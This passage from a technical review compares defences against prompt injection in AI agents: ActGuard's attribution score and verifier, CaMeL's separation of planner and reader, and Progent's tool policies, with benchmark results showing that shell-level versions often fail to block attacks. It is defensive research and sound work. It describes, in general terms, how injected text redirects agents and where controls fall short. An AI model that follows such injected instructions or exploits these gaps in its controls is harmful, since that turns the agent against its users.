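To find the passage behind an unexpected tool, ActGuard measures how the model's choice changes when each passage is hidden. Let $f$ be the tool the agent proposes, $g$ the most likely of the expected tools, $H$ the context and $H \setminus s$ the context without passage $s$. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of tool names, the score is

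$$\Delta(s) = \log\frac{P(f \mid H)}{P(f \mid H \setminus s)} - \log\frac{P(g \mid H)}{P(g \mid H \setminus s)}$$

Suppose hiding a passage lowers the probability of the unexpected tool from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises that of the expected tool from 0.2 to 0.8. The score is then $\log 6 + \log 4$, or about 3.2. ActGuard sends any passage with a score above 0 to the verifier. A high score shows that the passage influenced the choice of tool, but a useful error message can also influence it, so the system needs a verifier.

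The main test used AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, daily life and GitHub tasks in which some instructions from third parties are legitimate. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, ActGuard reduced the attack success rate from 51.1% to 2.1%. Under attack, the agent completed 47.5% of users' tasks with ActGuard and 35.4% without a defence. Two attacks aimed at ActGuard did not raise the success rate, but ActGuard's own designers wrote them.

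Of the passages that the verifier flagged as injections, 87.5% were injections, and the rest contained harmless text that the agent might have needed. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, only 69% of flagged passages were injections, and the agent completed 24% of tasks under attack. ActGuard also roughly doubled the average time per task, from 54 to 106 seconds.

In the daily-life tasks, removing the step that traces the details of an action raised the attack success rate from 3.0% to 24.5%. This tracing would probably matter even more for a coding agent, because an injected shell command uses the same tool as a legitimate one.

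### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

In the usual agent loop, one model reads everything and chooses every action. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides this work between two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan step by step. Suppose a maintainer asks CaMeL to label issue 41 with the part of the project that the issue concerns.

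1. A planning model sees the maintainer's request but not the issue. It writes a short program: fetch the issue, find out which part of the project it concerns, and apply the matching label.
2. The interpreter fetches the issue and records that a stranger wrote it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the issue and returns the name of one part of the project.
4. Before it applies the label, the interpreter checks the rules on where data may go. It can use a value from a stranger's issue to label that issue, but it can't put private data in a public comment.
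5. The interpreter applies the label.

An injection in the issue can make the second model return the wrong name, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program without seeing the issue. The rules in step 4 also limit what the attacker can do with a wrong value. The protection doesn't depend on how either model reacts to hostile text, which makes this approach much closer to a parameterised query than training or detection is.

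Now suppose the maintainer asks CaMeL to fix the bug described in issue 41. The planning model can't tell which file contains the bug without reading the issue, the code and probably the output of a test. If it reads them, untrusted text reaches the planner. If the second model reads them and writes the fix instead, an attacker may be able to influence the code that the plan runs next.

Other designs have similar problems. Progent (Shi et al., 2025) checks each tool call against a least-privilege policy and blocks any call the policy doesn't allow. A catalogue of design patterns (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) includes plan-then-execute and context isolation, and CaMeL uses versions of both.

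| Design | How it limits an injection | Difficulty in a software project |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | It often has to read the code to know what to do |
| Context isolation | The model that chooses actions never receives the outside text | Fixing a bug requires its details |
| CaMeL | Combines a fixed plan with isolation and rules on where data may go | Both of the difficulties above |
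| Progent | The harness denies any tool call outside the policy | A policy that allows the shell allows a great many actions |

The ActGuard paper measured how often plans made in advance matched what the agent then did. On AgentDyn, a plan for the whole task matched in only 10% to 16% of cases, depending on the model, and never when there was an attack. Predictions of just the next tool matched in 59% to 72% of cases without an attack. In the paper's test of CaMeL under attack, no attack succeeded, but the agent also completed none of the users' tasks.

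These designs suit narrow, repeated jobs such as sorting issues, where a developer can decide the steps in advance. Willison adds that published designs for application developers don't help users who connect their own tools. A user who adds an MCP server to a coding agent may create the three-part combination without realising it.

### System-level limits on shell commands

Nguyen and colleagues adapted both systems and tested them on a coding agent that does everything through the shell, which neither was designed for. For Progent, they broke each command into its parts and compared these with a list of actions allowed for the user's task. For CaMeL, they kept only the principle of fixing the data-flow rules from the trusted request, and blocked commands that broke those rules. They did not rebuild the planner and the separate reader.

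They ran 200 combinations of attack and task for each model under each condition.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
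| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Neither Progent nor the CaMeL-style rules clearly reduced successful attacks on any model. Nine of the ten changes in attack success were small enough to be due to chance, and the other was an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where this was measured. The CaMeL-style rules usually caused a smaller drop, though they cut GPT-4o-mini's completed tasks by over two fifths.

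The benchmark's scoring may understate the benefit of permission limits. Its language-model judge checks for any influence on the agent's decisions, so an agent that tried to follow an injection could count as compromised even if the defence blocked the command. A fairer test of these limits would count only the harm that occurred.

Nguyen and colleagues restrict their conclusion to these shell versions, and the CaMeL implementation that completed no tasks on AgentDyn was a different one. But many of the benchmark's attacks would be hard for any such policy to block, because they use the same kinds of command as legitimate programming tasks. To block only the harmful commands, the policy would have to specify which edits the task needs, and the user's request rarely includes that information.
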